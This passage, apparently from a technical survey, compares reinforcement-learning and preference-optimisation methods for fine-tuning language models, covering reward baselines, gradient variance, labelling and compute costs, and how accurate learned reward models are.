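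Dividing by the standard deviation causes a more serious bias, because the divisor differs from prompt to prompt. With a checker and large groups, the divisor is 0.5 for a prompt with a 50% success rate and about 0.1 for one with a 99% success rate. The division therefore scales up updates from the nearly solved prompt about five times as much as those from the other, and training no longer maximises the average reward. *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the division does not improve performance and leaves it out of its main experiments.

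REINFORCE++ subtracts the average reward across all prompts in the batch. This average includes the response's own reward, which shortens the average gradient by only 1/256 in a batch of 64 prompts with four responses each. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues write that this baseline has a substantial bias if prompts differ in difficulty. They mean that it can be far from a prompt's average reward, which makes the gradient noisier but does not change its average direction.

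The batch mean can still be less noisy than RLOO when each prompt has few responses. Suppose half the prompts have a success rate of 20% and the other half 80%, so that rewards for a single prompt have a variance of 0.16. With two responses per prompt, the RLOO baseline for each response is the other response's reward, and its average squared error is 0.16. With eight responses, the error falls to 0.023. The batch mean is always 0.3 away from the prompt's true mean, so its squared error is 0.09 in both cases.

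In the favourable case, where the greedy answer is correct on the easy prompts and wrong on the hard ones, the greedy baseline has an error of 0.04 in this example. If greedy answers were correct only as often as sampled ones, the error would be 0.16, the same as for one random response.

The greedy response also uses up a generation that could have served as a training sample. Suppose developers can afford K generations per prompt. RLOO trains on all K, while ReMax uses one for the baseline and trains on K − 1. If the gradients of different responses are equally long and nearly perpendicular, the variance is proportional to

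Var(r)/(K − 1) for RLOO, and [Var(r) + (μ − b)²]/(K − 1) for ReMax

ReMax can then match RLOO only if the greedy score b equals the mean reward. The assumption of perpendicular gradients fails when there are few possible responses. In the running example with two generations, the variance is 0.94 for RLOO and 0.81 for ReMax. But the ReMax figure depends on greedy decoding breaking the tie in favour of B or C. If it chose A or D instead, the variance would be 2.31.

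### Measurements of gradient noise

Zeng, Zhou and colleagues propose a baseline that combines the RLOO average with the average of the other prompts in the batch:

b = (1 − λ) × mean of the prompt's other rewards + λ × mean of the other prompts' rewards

This adapts James-Stein shrinkage, a statistical method that reduces the total error of several estimates by moving them towards their common average. The weight λ is v/(v + s) times a factor close to 1, where v is the error of the RLOO baseline and s is the variance of the true mean rewards across prompts. For the prompts with success rates of 20% and 80%, λ is about 0.64 with two responses each and 0.20 with eight. The average squared error is 0.058 with two responses and 0.018 with eight, both lower than for RLOO or the batch mean. In practice, the training code estimates λ for each prompt from the rewards of the other prompts, which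 keeps the baseline independent of the response and the gradient unbiased.

Zeng, Zhou and colleagues measured gradient noise directly. They had Qwen3-4B-Base write 256 responses to each of 128 mathematics questions and used the gradient from all these responses as a reference, since it closely approximates the true gradient. They then drew 20 batches of 64 questions, with two, four or eight responses per question, and measured the squared distance between each batch's gradient and the reference. They did this for RLOO, REINFORCE++, ReMax and the shrinkage baseline.

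Shrinkage reduced the distance by 12.5% with two responses per question, 8.6% with four and 5.7% with eight. The paper does not name the baseline for these reductions, but it is probably RLOO, which it uses for comparison in most other experiments. The three percentages differ in sample size, not in baseline, so they do not measure how much noisier ReMax is than RLOO or REINFORCE++.

A more accurate baseline could reduce the noise further. If gradient lengths do not depend on the reward, replacing the RLOO baseline with the exact mean reward would reduce the variance by 1/K with K responses per prompt, which is 50% with two, 25% with four and 12.5% with eight. The remaining noise comes from sampling the responses, and only more samples can reduce it.

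The clearest result for ReMax comes from Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, who tested the accuracy of each method's baseline. They estimated the mean reward of each question from 128 responses and compared it with the baselines at several points in training. The shrinkage baseline was closer to this mean than those of RLOO, REINFORCE++ and ReMax at every sample size. Its squared error was 39.4%, 25.1% and 13.4% lower than RLOO's with two, four and eight responses, respectively.

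Zeng, Zhou and colleagues also tracked gradient variance over entire training runs. In four experiments, it was 11.2% to 67.1% lower with shrinkage than with RLOO. These larger figures are harder to interpret because the two runs in each comparison soon have different policies, and a more confident policy usually has less variable gradients under any baseline. The test with saved responses avoids this problem by applying every baseline to the same model.

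### Does lower variance improve training?

Li and colleagues found plain REINFORCE too noisy for large language models. When they fine-tuned OPT-1.3B, REINFORCE had larger gradients and reached a lower reward than ReMax. *Back to Basics* (2024), which brought RLOO to language models, takes a more favourable view of REINFORCE. The paper treats the whole response as one action and describes the average of all rewards seen so far in training as a strong baseline that needs no extra parameters.

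The disagreement is partly about different algorithms, since the REINFORCE that performed badly in Li and colleagues' experiment had no baseline. Subtracting a running average removes the arbitrary offset in the rewards, which is the largest avoidable source of noise, but Li and colleagues object that the average does not adapt to the prompt. If the rewards for one prompt are all near −8 and those for another are all near 7, a running average of −0.5 makes every sampled response to the first prompt less likely and every sampled response to the second more likely, regardless of which responses are better. Rewards in Li and colleagues' Llama-2-7B run still ranged from −8.1 to 7.6 after a full pass over the data.

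One argument for REINFORCE is that training begins with a capable model, which reduces the absolute noise in the gradient but not necessarily the noise relative to the signal. Such a model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible responses, so its gradients should vary less than those of the randomly initialised networks for which reinforcement learning researchers developed their variance-reduction techniques. With two possible responses, rewards of 10 and 8, and no baseline, raising the probability of the better response from 0.4 to 0.99 reduces the variance from 40.6 to 1.3. However, the squared length of the average gradient falls from 0.46 to 0.0008, so the ratio of noise to signal rises from 88 to about 1,600. A strong starting model helps more clearly by producing good responses often enough for the policy to learn from them.

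Another argument is that a baseline mainly affects how aggressively the policy commits to the responses it samples. Suppose the rewards are again 10 and 8, with p = 0.4 and a learning rate of 0.1. Without a baseline, drawing y₁ raises p to 0.69 and drawing y₂ lowers it to 0.26, because both rewards are positive and the update favours whichever response the policy drew. There is a 36% chance that the policy draws y₂ three times in a row, which leaves p at 0.15. The better response, y₁, is then rarely sampled, so recovery is slow. With the mean reward as the baseline, p rises to 0.435 after drawing y₁ and to 0.415 after drawing y₂, so both draws make the better response more likely.

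The baseline in this example reduces both aggressiveness and variance, so the example doesn't separate their effects. But two baselines can give the same variance and have opposite effects on the policy. Baselines of 5.2 and 13.2 are equally far from the optimal baseline of 9.2, so both give a variance of 7.68. At 5.2, both advantages are positive, so the policy reinforces whichever response it draws and risks committing early to the worse one. At 13.2, both advantages are negative, so the policy moves away from whichever response it draws and keeps trying the other, which avoids that risk.

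Li and colleagues mention a 2022 result by Mei and colleagues that variance reduction is not the key role of a baseline in natural policy gradient. The result does not carry over directly to ReMax, because natural policy gradient rescales each update according to how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. Still, variance alone is an incomplete measure. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0 and p = 0.9, the greedy baseline produces 81 times more variance than using no baseline, yet no draw lowers the probability of the better response in either case.

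Better baselines gave a modest benefit in experiments. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using six baselines and five random seeds per setting. Shrinkage had the best average accuracy, at 55.2%, 57.3% and 58.9% with two, four and eight responses per question. ReMax's results were modest throughout. But the gap between the best and worst baselines was never much more than two percentage points, while using eight responses instead of two raised accuracy by two to five points with every baseline.

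The gains over RLOO were sometimes larger on other tasks, with relative improvements of 2.3% to 5.5% in mathematics for two larger Qwen models. Shrinkage also helped when the reward came from a model trained on preference pairs. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters won 56.7% of comparisons on Arena-Hard-v0.1 with shrinkage, against 55.3% with RLOO. These experiments support using better baselines, but they can't separate the effect of lower variance from that of less aggressive updates, because changing the baseline changes both.

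### Are ReMax gradients less noisy than DPO gradients?

Li and colleagues also compared ReMax with DPO by training Llama-2-7B on a dialogue dataset. The gradient norm (the length of the gradient vector) was smaller for ReMax, and they present this as a sign of stable training. They use the norm instead of the variance because storing many separate gradients takes too much memory.

Using the gradient norm in place of the variance is reasonable when both methods estimate the same average gradient at the same policy. The mean squared norm is the variance plus the squared length of the average gradient, so if the averages are equal, a larger mean squared norm means more noise. This condition holds for ReMax and plain REINFORCE at the start of training, but not for ReMax and DPO, which minimise different losses. Multiplying a loss by ten multiplies the gradient's norm by ten and its variance by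 a hundred, but doesn't change the ratio of noise to signal.

Li and colleagues give two reasons for ReMax's smaller gradient norm. The DPO gradient contains the log-probability gradients of two responses, while the ReMax gradient contains only one. ReMax can also divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, which DPO cannot do without changing its preference model. This division alone shrinks the gradient of a 200-token response by a factor of 200, but common optimisers such as Adam largely cancel such changes of scale because they divide each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. The second log-probability gradient in DPO does not indicate extra noise either, since the RLOO gradient for two responses also contains two, which allow it to use both samples.

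A fair comparison would hold each policy fixed, compute gradients from many batches, and divide their variance by the squared length of their average. DPO has an advantage in this test because its gradient varies only with the pairs in the batch, whereas ReMax's can also change each time it samples a response to the same prompt. A DPO gradient computed from the whole dataset would have no sampling noise, though it could still point in the wrong direction if the labels are few or mistaken.

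### Errors from a limited number of labels

If n people compare A with B in the running example, the implied reward gap is the log of the ratio between the votes for A and the votes for B. For large n, its standard error is about

1 / √(n P(1 − P))

where P is the true probability of preferring A. With 100 votes, the estimated gap between A and B is 1 with a standard error of 0.23, and the gap between A and D is 3 with a standard error of 0.47. Comparisons say least about large gaps, because nearly everyone gives the same answer. With only five votes, the chance that they are unanimous is 21% for A and B and 78% for A and D, and a unanimous vote gives an infinite estimate. DPO usually has only one label per pair.

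Ratings can carry more information per judgement than comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model, the random error in each perceived reward has a standard deviation of 1.28. If people could report perceived rewards accurately, subtracting one rating from another would estimate the reward gap with a variance of 3.3. Matching that precision would take about 1.5 votes comparing A with B, and 6.7 votes comparing A with D. Real ratings also contain errors that averaging does not remove, such as one annotator's habit of scoring everything high.

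The effect of rating errors depends on the loss. Suppose A's true rating is 1 higher than B's, and both ratings have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. With a regression loss on the reward gap, the learned gap is still 1 on average, because positive and negative errors cancel. InfoNCA converts the ratings into soft labels nonlinearly, so the errors no longer cancel. At α = 1, the average soft label for A is 0.712 instead of 0.731, which gives a learned gap of 0.90. At very low temperatures, such as the default of 0.01 for UltraFeedback, only the ranking matters. The errors then make B outrank A in about 8% of cases, and each time the loss treats B as the clear winner.

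A further error comes from which pairs happen to be in the data. It matters most when preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. In the cycle from the first section, for example, two-thirds of people prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. If the dataset contains all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives the responses equal rewards. If by chance it contains only the first two pairs, the best fit puts the first response 1.39 above the third, although most people prefer the third.

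Variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), a method from 2025, addresses this error with an auxiliary preference model. This model reads both responses and predicts how likely people are to prefer each, so it can represent a cycle. The training loss then has two parts:

average over labelled pairs of [loss with the real label − loss with the predicted preference]
+ average over new pairs from π_ref of [loss with the predicted preference]

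The new pairs need no human labels, so developers can generate as many as their budget allows. If the labelled responses also came from π_ref, the two terms with predicted preferences cancel on average, however poor the predictions are. The auxiliary model therefore works much like a baseline in a policy gradient, leaving the training target unchanged and removing more noise when its predictions are better.

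The auxiliary model helps little when the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the policy can represent the true rewards. Every pair is then consistent with the same reward gaps, so it matters much less which pairs the dataset contains, and the remaining error comes from randomness in the labels. The auxiliary model cannot remove that randomness, because the real labels are still in the first part of the loss. The cancellation also fails if the labelled responses came from other models, as they did in UltraFeedback, and errors in the auxiliary model's predictions can then shift the policy that training aims for.

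## What data and computing does each method need?

DPO, InfoNCA and NCA train on labelled responses, which developers collect once and can reuse. ReMax needs only prompts and a scorer, but it generates two responses for each prompt throughout training.

| Method | Stored data per prompt | Labels | Responses generated in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Two responses | Which one is better | None |
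| InfoNCA, NCA | Two responses | Which one is better | None |
| InfoNCA, NCA | K responses | A rating for each | None |
| DRO | One response | A rating | None |
| ReMax | The prompt alone | None, if a scorer already exists | Two |

The condition in the last row matters because a learned reward model needs its own labels. Li and colleagues divided the 112,000 training samples of full-hh-rlhf, a dialogue dataset, into 20% for supervised fine-tuning, 40% for the reward model and 40% for ReMax. ReMax used only the prompts from its share, but the reward model had already used about 45,000 labelled pairs. A checker for mathematics needs the known solution to every problem but no preference labels.

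### Counting labels

Four responses need four ratings, or six comparisons to cover every pair. Developers rarely need all six, and if the judgements are consistent, sorting the responses takes at most five.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, comparing A with B, B with C, and C with D is enough to estimate every gap in the running example. The gap between A and D is the sum of the other three. With 100 votes on each of these pairs, the estimate of that gap has a standard error of 0.39, compared with 0.47 for 100 votes that compare A with D directly. This takes three times as many votes, but it also measures the smaller gaps. Ratings therefore save less annotation than they would if every pair had to be compared.

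### What UltraFeedback loses when developers cut it down to pairs

UltraFeedback has roughly 64,000 prompts with four responses each, so it contains about 256,000 ratings from GPT-4. These ratings imply an order for up to 384,000 pairs of responses. The dataset is usually reduced to 64,000 pairs by matching the best response to each prompt with a random other one. This keeps half the responses and a sixth of the comparisons, but discards how far apart the ratings were.

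The reduction can also make DPO penalize good responses. In the running example, B is the second-best response, but it can enter the reduced dataset only as the rejected response in a pair with A. DPO then at first lowers B's likelihood as strongly as it would lower D's. The reduced dataset has no pair showing that B is better than C or D.

Developers can keep more of the ranking by pairing the best response with each of the other three, or by using all six pairs. If the training code handles each pair separately, the policy processes six responses per prompt for three pairs and twelve for six pairs, compared with two for a single pair. InfoNCA and NCA process four responses per prompt and can use every rating. Their training pass over UltraFeedback therefore takes about twice as much computation as DPO's with one pair per prompt, but less than DPO's with three or six. A DPO implementation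 that computes each response's log-probability once and reuses it in every pair would also process only four responses. A later section discusses whether the extra responses improve the trained model.

All these offline methods also need log-probabilities under the reference policy. This policy never changes, so developers can compute the log-probabilities once, store them with the data and remove the policy from memory.

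### Are ratings or comparisons more reliable?

Ziegler and colleagues stopped using ratings because people applied them inconsistently. How much this matters depends on how developers assign responses to raters. If one person rates all four responses to a prompt and always gives a point too many, the extra point cancels in the soft labels of InfoNCA and NCA. If a generous person rates one response and a strict person rates another, the error does not cancel and can reverse the order of the two responses. A comparison avoids this error because the same person sees both responses.

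People also differ in how much of the rating scale they use. If someone rates from 4 to 7 where others rate from 1 to 10, the gaps between their ratings are a third as large, which has the same effect on the soft labels as tripling α. This doesn't affect comparisons, because they record only the order.

Ratings are better than pairwise choices at recording that two responses are about equally good, because equal ratings give equal soft labels. An annotator who must choose between two such responses picks one almost at random, and DPO treats that choice like any other preference. Letting annotators declare a tie would solve the problem, but the standard DPO loss can't represent ties.

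GPT-4 avoids some of the difficulties human raters have when it rates all the responses to a prompt by the same standard. It can still be biased, for example towards longer answers, which would affect both its ratings and its comparisons.

### Memory

A model in training needs far more memory than a frozen one. A common configuration stores each parameter of a frozen model in 2 bytes, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 GB. Training adds 2 bytes per parameter for the gradient and 12 for the AdamW optimiser, which keeps a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB, not counting the intermediate results that the backward pass needs.

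| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Memory for 7B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value model | Reference policy, reward model | 252 GB |
| ReMax | Policy | Reference policy, reward model | 140 GB |
| DPO, InfoNCA, NCA | Policy | Reference policy | 126 GB |

By this estimate, removing the value model saves 44% of PPO's memory. Li and colleagues found that the value model and everything needed to train it used 46% of the memory, while the reward model used only 4%. Most of PPO's extra memory use therefore comes from the value model, and keeping an explicit reward adds little.

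The estimate also fits what Li and colleagues could run on A800 GPUs with 80 GB each. ReMax fitted on four of them, but PPO did not, because intermediate results need a lot of memory on top of the 252 GB. Neither method fitted on a single GPU. PPO ran only with offloading, which keeps the optimiser's data in the computer's main memory and moves it to and from the GPU during training. This saves GPU memory but slows every update.

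### Time for one epoch

Li and colleagues timed one pass over 33,000 samples of 512 tokens with Llama-2-7B. The generation and backward times in the table are for one training step.

| GPUs | Method | Offloading | Largest batch | Generation | Backward pass | Whole epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ReMax | No | 96 | 9.2 s | 4.0 s | 1.8 h |
| 4 | ReMax | Yes | 152 | 10.4 s | 14.0 s | 2.0 h |
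| 4 | PPO | Yes | 112 | 4.7 s | 24.6 s | 2.9 h |
| 1 | ReMax | Yes | 38 | 11.0 s | 16.7 s | 9.1 h |
| 1 | PPO | Yes | 30 | 5.2 s | 30.4 s | 12.8 h |

DPO took 1.4 hours on four GPUs, and its largest batch was 96, the same as for ReMax without offloading. Li and colleagues report that ReMax is about 1.6 times as fast as PPO, but they compare ReMax without offloading (1.8 hours) to PPO with offloading (2.9 hours). When both use offloading, ReMax is 1.45 times as fast on four GPUs and 1.41 times as fast on one.

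The step times multiplied by the number of steps account for 1.3 of ReMax's 1.8 hours and 2.4 of PPO's 2.9 hours. The remaining half hour in each case presumably goes to work such as scoring responses and computing log-probabilities.

### What the comparison with DPO leaves out

On these figures, ReMax takes 1.3 times as long as DPO, and Li and colleagues call the two methods comparable in efficiency. But the 1.8 hours cover only the last stage of training. ReMax first needs a reward model trained on labelled pairs, which DPO can use directly.

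The time needed to train the reward model can be roughly estimated by assuming that a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass. For each response, DPO runs a forward and a backward pass through the policy and a forward pass through the reference policy, which together take as long as four forward passes. Training a reward model of the same size needs no reference policy, so it takes as long as three. On the same pairs, it would need three-quarters of DPO's time, or about an hour, which brings ReMax to 2.9 hours in total, twice as long as DPO.

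Measured times vary widely around this estimate. Li and colleagues cite a case in which PPO took about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning and reward-model training together, which would put those two stages at 0.7 hours combined here. *GenARM* (2024) reports 3.3 hours for one epoch of training a 7-billion-parameter reward model on a filtered version of the HH-RLHF dialogue data. That run used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. Differences in hardware, data and model size make these times hard to compare, but the missing stage is not negligible next to a ReMax run of 1.8 hours.

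However, developers need to train a reward model only once and can reuse it across many training runs. If they download a public reward model such as UltraRM-13B, they need compute only to run it, and in that case the comparison of 1.8 and 1.4 hours is fair.

### One generation against one backward pass

Let g be the time to generate one response per prompt, and b the time to run the backward pass and update one model. PPO generates once and trains two models. ReMax generates twice and trains one. Li and colleagues write the time per step as

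PPO: g + 2b
ReMax: 2g + b

The difference is b − g, so ReMax is faster only if generating responses takes less time than training a model on them. Li and colleagues write that this is usually the case. With offloading, PPO took 4.7 seconds to generate responses and 12.3 seconds to train each model.

Without offloading, ReMax took 13.2 seconds for a batch, with 9.2 seconds spent on two generations (4.6 each) and 4.0 on the backward pass. By the formulas, PPO would have taken 12.6 seconds for the same batch if it had fitted in memory. ReMax was therefore faster on four GPUs because it used less memory and avoided the slow offloaded updates.

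The formulas are approximate. PPO can make several passes over each batch of responses, which adds backward passes but also gets more training from each response. ReMax's second response may take less time than the first, because GPUs generate large batches efficiently. In the runs with offloading, increasing the batch from 112 to 152 prompts raised the time to generate one response per prompt from 4.7 to only 5.2 seconds.

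RLOO and GRPO sample a group of K responses per prompt, train on all of them, and need no value model. Their time per prompt is K(g + b). A method with one response per prompt and a baseline that takes almost no time to compute would take g + b. The next table sets b to 1 and varies g.

| Method | Time per prompt | g = 1/3 | g = 1 | g = 3 | Responses trained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | g + 2b | 2.3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
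| ReMax | 2g + b | 1.7 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Group of eight | 8(g + b) | 10.7 | 16 | 32 | 8 |
| One response, free baseline | g + b | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Sampling a group of eight responses takes a lot of computation per prompt, but only g + b for each response used in training. When generation is slow, ReMax needs the most computation per trained response, because it generates and scores a greedy response that it doesn't train on.

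### Long reasoning outputs

When responses are long, generating them often takes more time than updating the policy. The policy generates tokens one after another, whereas the backward pass processes all the tokens of a finished response together. Each unfinished response also occupies memory in proportion to its length, so fewer long responses fit on a GPU at once. The update can't begin until the longest response in the batch is finished.

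Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, used ReMax and other methods to train two reasoning models on mathematics problems, with responses of up to 8,192 tokens scored by a checker. For the 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 52.5% to 57.1% with ReMax, 57.0% with RLOO, 56.4% with PPO and 57.4% with GRPO. ReMax therefore still works at this length, and it came close to GRPO while generating two responses per prompt instead of eight.

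The paper's own method, sequence-level PPO (SPPO), reached 58.1% accuracy with one response per prompt. Its value model takes only the prompt as input and predicts the probability of a correct answer, which serves as the baseline for every token in the response. Because the value model does not process thousands of tokens of reasoning, training it takes much less computation than the second b in PPO's formula. It can also be smaller than the policy. With a value model of 1.5 billion parameters, SPPO used 12.8% less memory and reached 58.6% accuracy.

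Wang and colleagues report that SPPO matched GRPO's best result 5.9 times as fast. They attribute this to more frequent updates, because SPPO doesn't wait for eight responses to every prompt. A response takes about g + b in both methods, so the speedup can't come from less computing per response.

The value model's predictions were only moderately accurate. On 200 prompts, their correlation with the policy's actual success rate was 0.64, and they were too close to the middle, at about 0.5 for problems the policy almost never solved. With a baseline of 0.5, a rare success on such a problem gets an advantage of 0.5 and every failure gets −0.5. Wang and colleagues consider this helpful because the success gets a strongly positive advantage, but an accurate baseline near zero would double that advantage and leave failures with almost no effect.

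### More prompts or more responses per prompt?

If developers can afford B responses in a training step, they can spread them over many prompts or concentrate them on a few. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, derive how this choice affects gradient noise. With m responses to each of B/m prompts and a fixed baseline for every prompt,

gradient variance = (W + m × S)/B

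W is the variance among responses to the same prompt, and S is the variance of the average gradient across prompts. If W is 4 and S is 1, for example, the variance is 5/B with one response per prompt and 12/B with eight. More responses to the same prompt reduce only the contribution from W, while new prompts reduce the contributions from both W and S.

Choi and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, using the same precomputed baselines for both allocations. Eight responses per prompt consistently gave noisier gradients than one. The difference was larger when the prompts came from several domains, where gradients vary more between prompts.

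In practice the baseline is not fixed, and GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt partly to estimate one. A method that samples only one response per prompt can benefit from more varied prompts only if it gets a good baseline another way.

### Baselines from earlier attempts

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) keeps a running estimate of the success rate for each prompt, made up of a count of successes and a count of failures. When the policy attempts the prompt again, the algorithm multiplies both counts by a factor below one, so that old results lose influence, and then adds the new result. The factor is smaller if the policy has changed a lot since the last attempt.

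Suppose the factor is 0.9 and the counts are 6 and 4, so the estimated success rate is 0.6. If the next response is correct, its advantage is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The counts then become 6.4 and 3.6, and the next baseline for this prompt is 0.64. The algorithm computes the advantage before it updates the counts, so the baseline does not depend on the new response and adds no bias.

Xu and Ding compared this method with GRPO on Qwen3-8B, which could run Python code while solving mathematics problems. Average accuracy over 32 attempts was nearly the same, at 56.0% for their method and 55.7% for GRPO. The difference was larger when they took the most common answer among the 32 attempts, with 63.8% for their method and 60.4% for GRPO.

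GRPO also wasted many of the responses it generated in this experiment. If all the responses in a group are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero. The share of samples in such groups rose from about 60% to over 80% during training. Some GRPO variants keep generating responses to a prompt until they have at least one success and one failure. Xu and Ding calculate that this takes an average of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 responses, where p is the success rate. That is 3 responses when p is 50%, and about 10 when p is 10% or 90%.

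Waiting for a whole group to finish also wastes time when response times vary widely, as they do with tools. In Xu and Ding's simulation, collecting 24 of the 48 responses started took 486 seconds in complete groups of eight and 112 seconds individually, a 4.35-fold speed-up. But keeping the first 24 to finish favours short responses, so a policy gradient computed from them no longer represents the policy's full range of responses. Without a correction, a real training run would be biased towards short answers.

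The running estimate also requires computation before training begins. Xu and Ding first draw eight responses to every prompt, though experiments with the same model and prompts can share them. The estimate is most useful when prompts recur. If each prompt appears only once in training, the baseline comes entirely from the eight initial responses.

### Baselines from other prompts

Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, combine stored responses from the reference policy with rewards from the current batch. They begin with the formula for the optimal policy from the first section. For a checker that gives 1 or 0, and a problem that the reference policy solves with probability p, the optimal policy at temperature α solves it with probability

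p exp(1/α) / (p exp(1/α) + 1 − p)

If p is 0.2, this gives 0.40 at α = 1 and 0.65 at α = 0.5. Lowering α therefore mimics the effect of further training. At each step, BASIS picks the α that best fits the rewards in the batch.

BASIS then corrects each prompt's predicted success rate by multiplying it by a factor that measures how the other prompts in the batch performed relative to their own predictions. If the other prompts earned 10% more than predicted, a prediction of 0.40 becomes 0.44. Gong and colleagues present this baseline as a weighted average of the other prompts' rewards, which simplifies to the same calculation. In their tests, the baseline's squared error was 69% lower than that of REINFORCE++ and also lower than that of a group average over eight responses.

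Training Qwen3-4B using GRPO with eight responses per prompt took 15.5 hours and reached an average accuracy of 47.1% on seven mathematics benchmarks. Replacing the group average with BASIS cut the training time to 8.3 hours, with an average accuracy of 47.3%. BASIS also halved the training time for two variants of GRPO, but accuracy was 0.9 and 2.1 percentage points lower.

However, the GRPO run had 300 steps and the BASIS run only 150. Both generated 512 responses per step, and a step took just over three minutes in each, as expected if each response takes g + b. BASIS saved time by stopping earlier. Gong and colleagues' table does not give GRPO's accuracy after 150 steps, so we can't tell from it how much faster BASIS learned.

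The reported hours also exclude the time spent generating the stored responses from the reference policy. Generating eight responses, as Xu and Ding do, for each of the 17,398 training prompts would produce about 139,000 responses, more than the 76,800 that BASIS generated during training. As with a reward model, this extra computing matters less if developers reuse the responses.

When each prompt had a single response, GRPO's average accuracy after 300 steps was 19.2% without a baseline and 43.1% with the REINFORCE++ baseline. One of the two GRPO variants measures changes in probability over whole responses instead of single tokens, and the baseline raised its accuracy much less, from 45.8% to 49.5%.

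### Baselines from the model's internal states

Choi and colleagues get their baseline from numbers the policy has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. As the network processes text, it computes long vectors called hidden states. A linear regression predicts the success rate from the hidden states at the end of the prompt and at the end of the reasoning, together with a measure of how uncertain the policy was about its tokens.

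POISE samples two responses per prompt and predicts the baseline for each from the hidden states of the other. The hidden states at the end of the reasoning depend on the sampled response, so using them in that response's own baseline would bias the gradient. In mathematics, Qwen3-4B reached an average accuracy of 50.1% with POISE, but only 40.7% with a version that sampled one response and predicted the baseline from that response's own hidden states. Another one-response version used only the prompt's hidden states, which kept the gradient unbiased, and reached 47.5%.

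In training on six domains with the same computing budget, POISE averaged 58.1% over 17 benchmarks, compared with 56.4% for RLOO with two responses per prompt and 56.8% for a GRPO variant with eight. The small gap between RLOO and the GRPO variant is consistent with the variance formula, because RLOO has a noisier baseline but uses four times as many prompts.

PPO with its value model reached 49.3% in the same mathematics experiment using one response per prompt, close to POISE and above both single-response versions of POISE. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, PPO improved the 7-billion-parameter model but lowered the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 45.0% to 44.1%. PPO's problems with long reasoning therefore seem to depend on the model and the training setup.

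ReMax could use any of these baselines instead of the greedy response. Using the prompt's hidden states or a stored estimate would cut its time per prompt from 2g + b to slightly more than g + b, a reduction of about 43% when generation takes three times as long as the backward pass.

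## How far can a learned reward be trusted on new responses?

Training and running a separate reward model takes memory and time that DPO saves. The extra memory and time are easiest to justify if the reward model ranks unfamiliar responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward, because ReMax and other online methods use it to score new text at every step. In experiments, the separate model is usually more accurate when the new responses differ from the training data mainly in wording, but this advantage can disappear or reverse when the subject changes. A policy that trains long enough against any learned score, even an accurate one, will also start to exploit its errors.

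### Accuracy on unseen pairs

A reward model and an implicit reward can come from the same language model, the same preference pairs and the same loss. They differ only in how they compute the reward. A reward model multiplies the hidden state at the end of the response by a set of learned weights, while the implicit reward uses the probability of each token.

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of reward from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one set of models on UltraFeedback and another on RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematics solutions. They measured accuracy as the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward, so guessing scores 50%. For the reworded tests, they used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase the UltraFeedback responses or translate them into French or Spanish.

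| Training data | Test responses | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Unseen pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, reworded | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Unseen pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
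| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

During training, a policy mostly generates new answers to familiar kinds of prompt, so the most relevant result for online methods is the explicit reward's ten-point lead on unseen UltraFeedback pairs. But when models trained on chat data are tested on mathematics and code, the implicit reward leads by ten points. Developers therefore can't assume that an explicit reward model will do better on prompts far from its training data. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for this reversal to future work.

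The explicit reward also separates responses more widely. On the unseen UltraFeedback pairs, the average gap between two responses was 1.01 standard deviations of the reward for explicit reward models and 0.81 for implicit ones. Wide gaps help policy gradient methods. ReMax multiplies its update by the difference between two scores, so it learns slowly from a reward model that ranks responses correctly but scores them almost equally.

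Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, found the same ordering in text summarisation. An explicit reward model predicted unseen preferences best, followed by an implicit reward without the reference policy, with DPO's full implicit reward last. They then used each reward to pick the best of N summaries written by a policy, and as N grew, the quality of the picks followed the same order. An explicit model much smaller than the policy picked almost as well as one of equal size.

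The benchmark *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models can follow a user's stated preference. Each of its 1,097 tasks has four responses in different styles and prompts that each suit only one of those responses. For example, one prompt asks for a precise definition of armed robbery for a legal document, and another asks for an explanation that will hold teenagers' attention. The 24 models tested include an explicit reward model and a DPO-trained model from the Tülu 3 family, both with 8 billion parameters.

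| Model | Pairs ranked correctly | Right response picked out of four |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 25% |
| Tülu 3 reward model | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Tülu 3 DPO model, implicit reward | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Best explicit reward model | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Weakest explicit reward model | 50.0% | 25.2% |

Zhou and Li call the Tülu comparison direct because the two models share a backbone, but they tested both models as released, without retraining them on common data. The developers built one model to score responses and the other to write them, and may have used different preference pairs or training settings. The seven-point gap could therefore come partly from the data. Razin and colleagues avoid this problem by training both kinds of reward on the same pairs.

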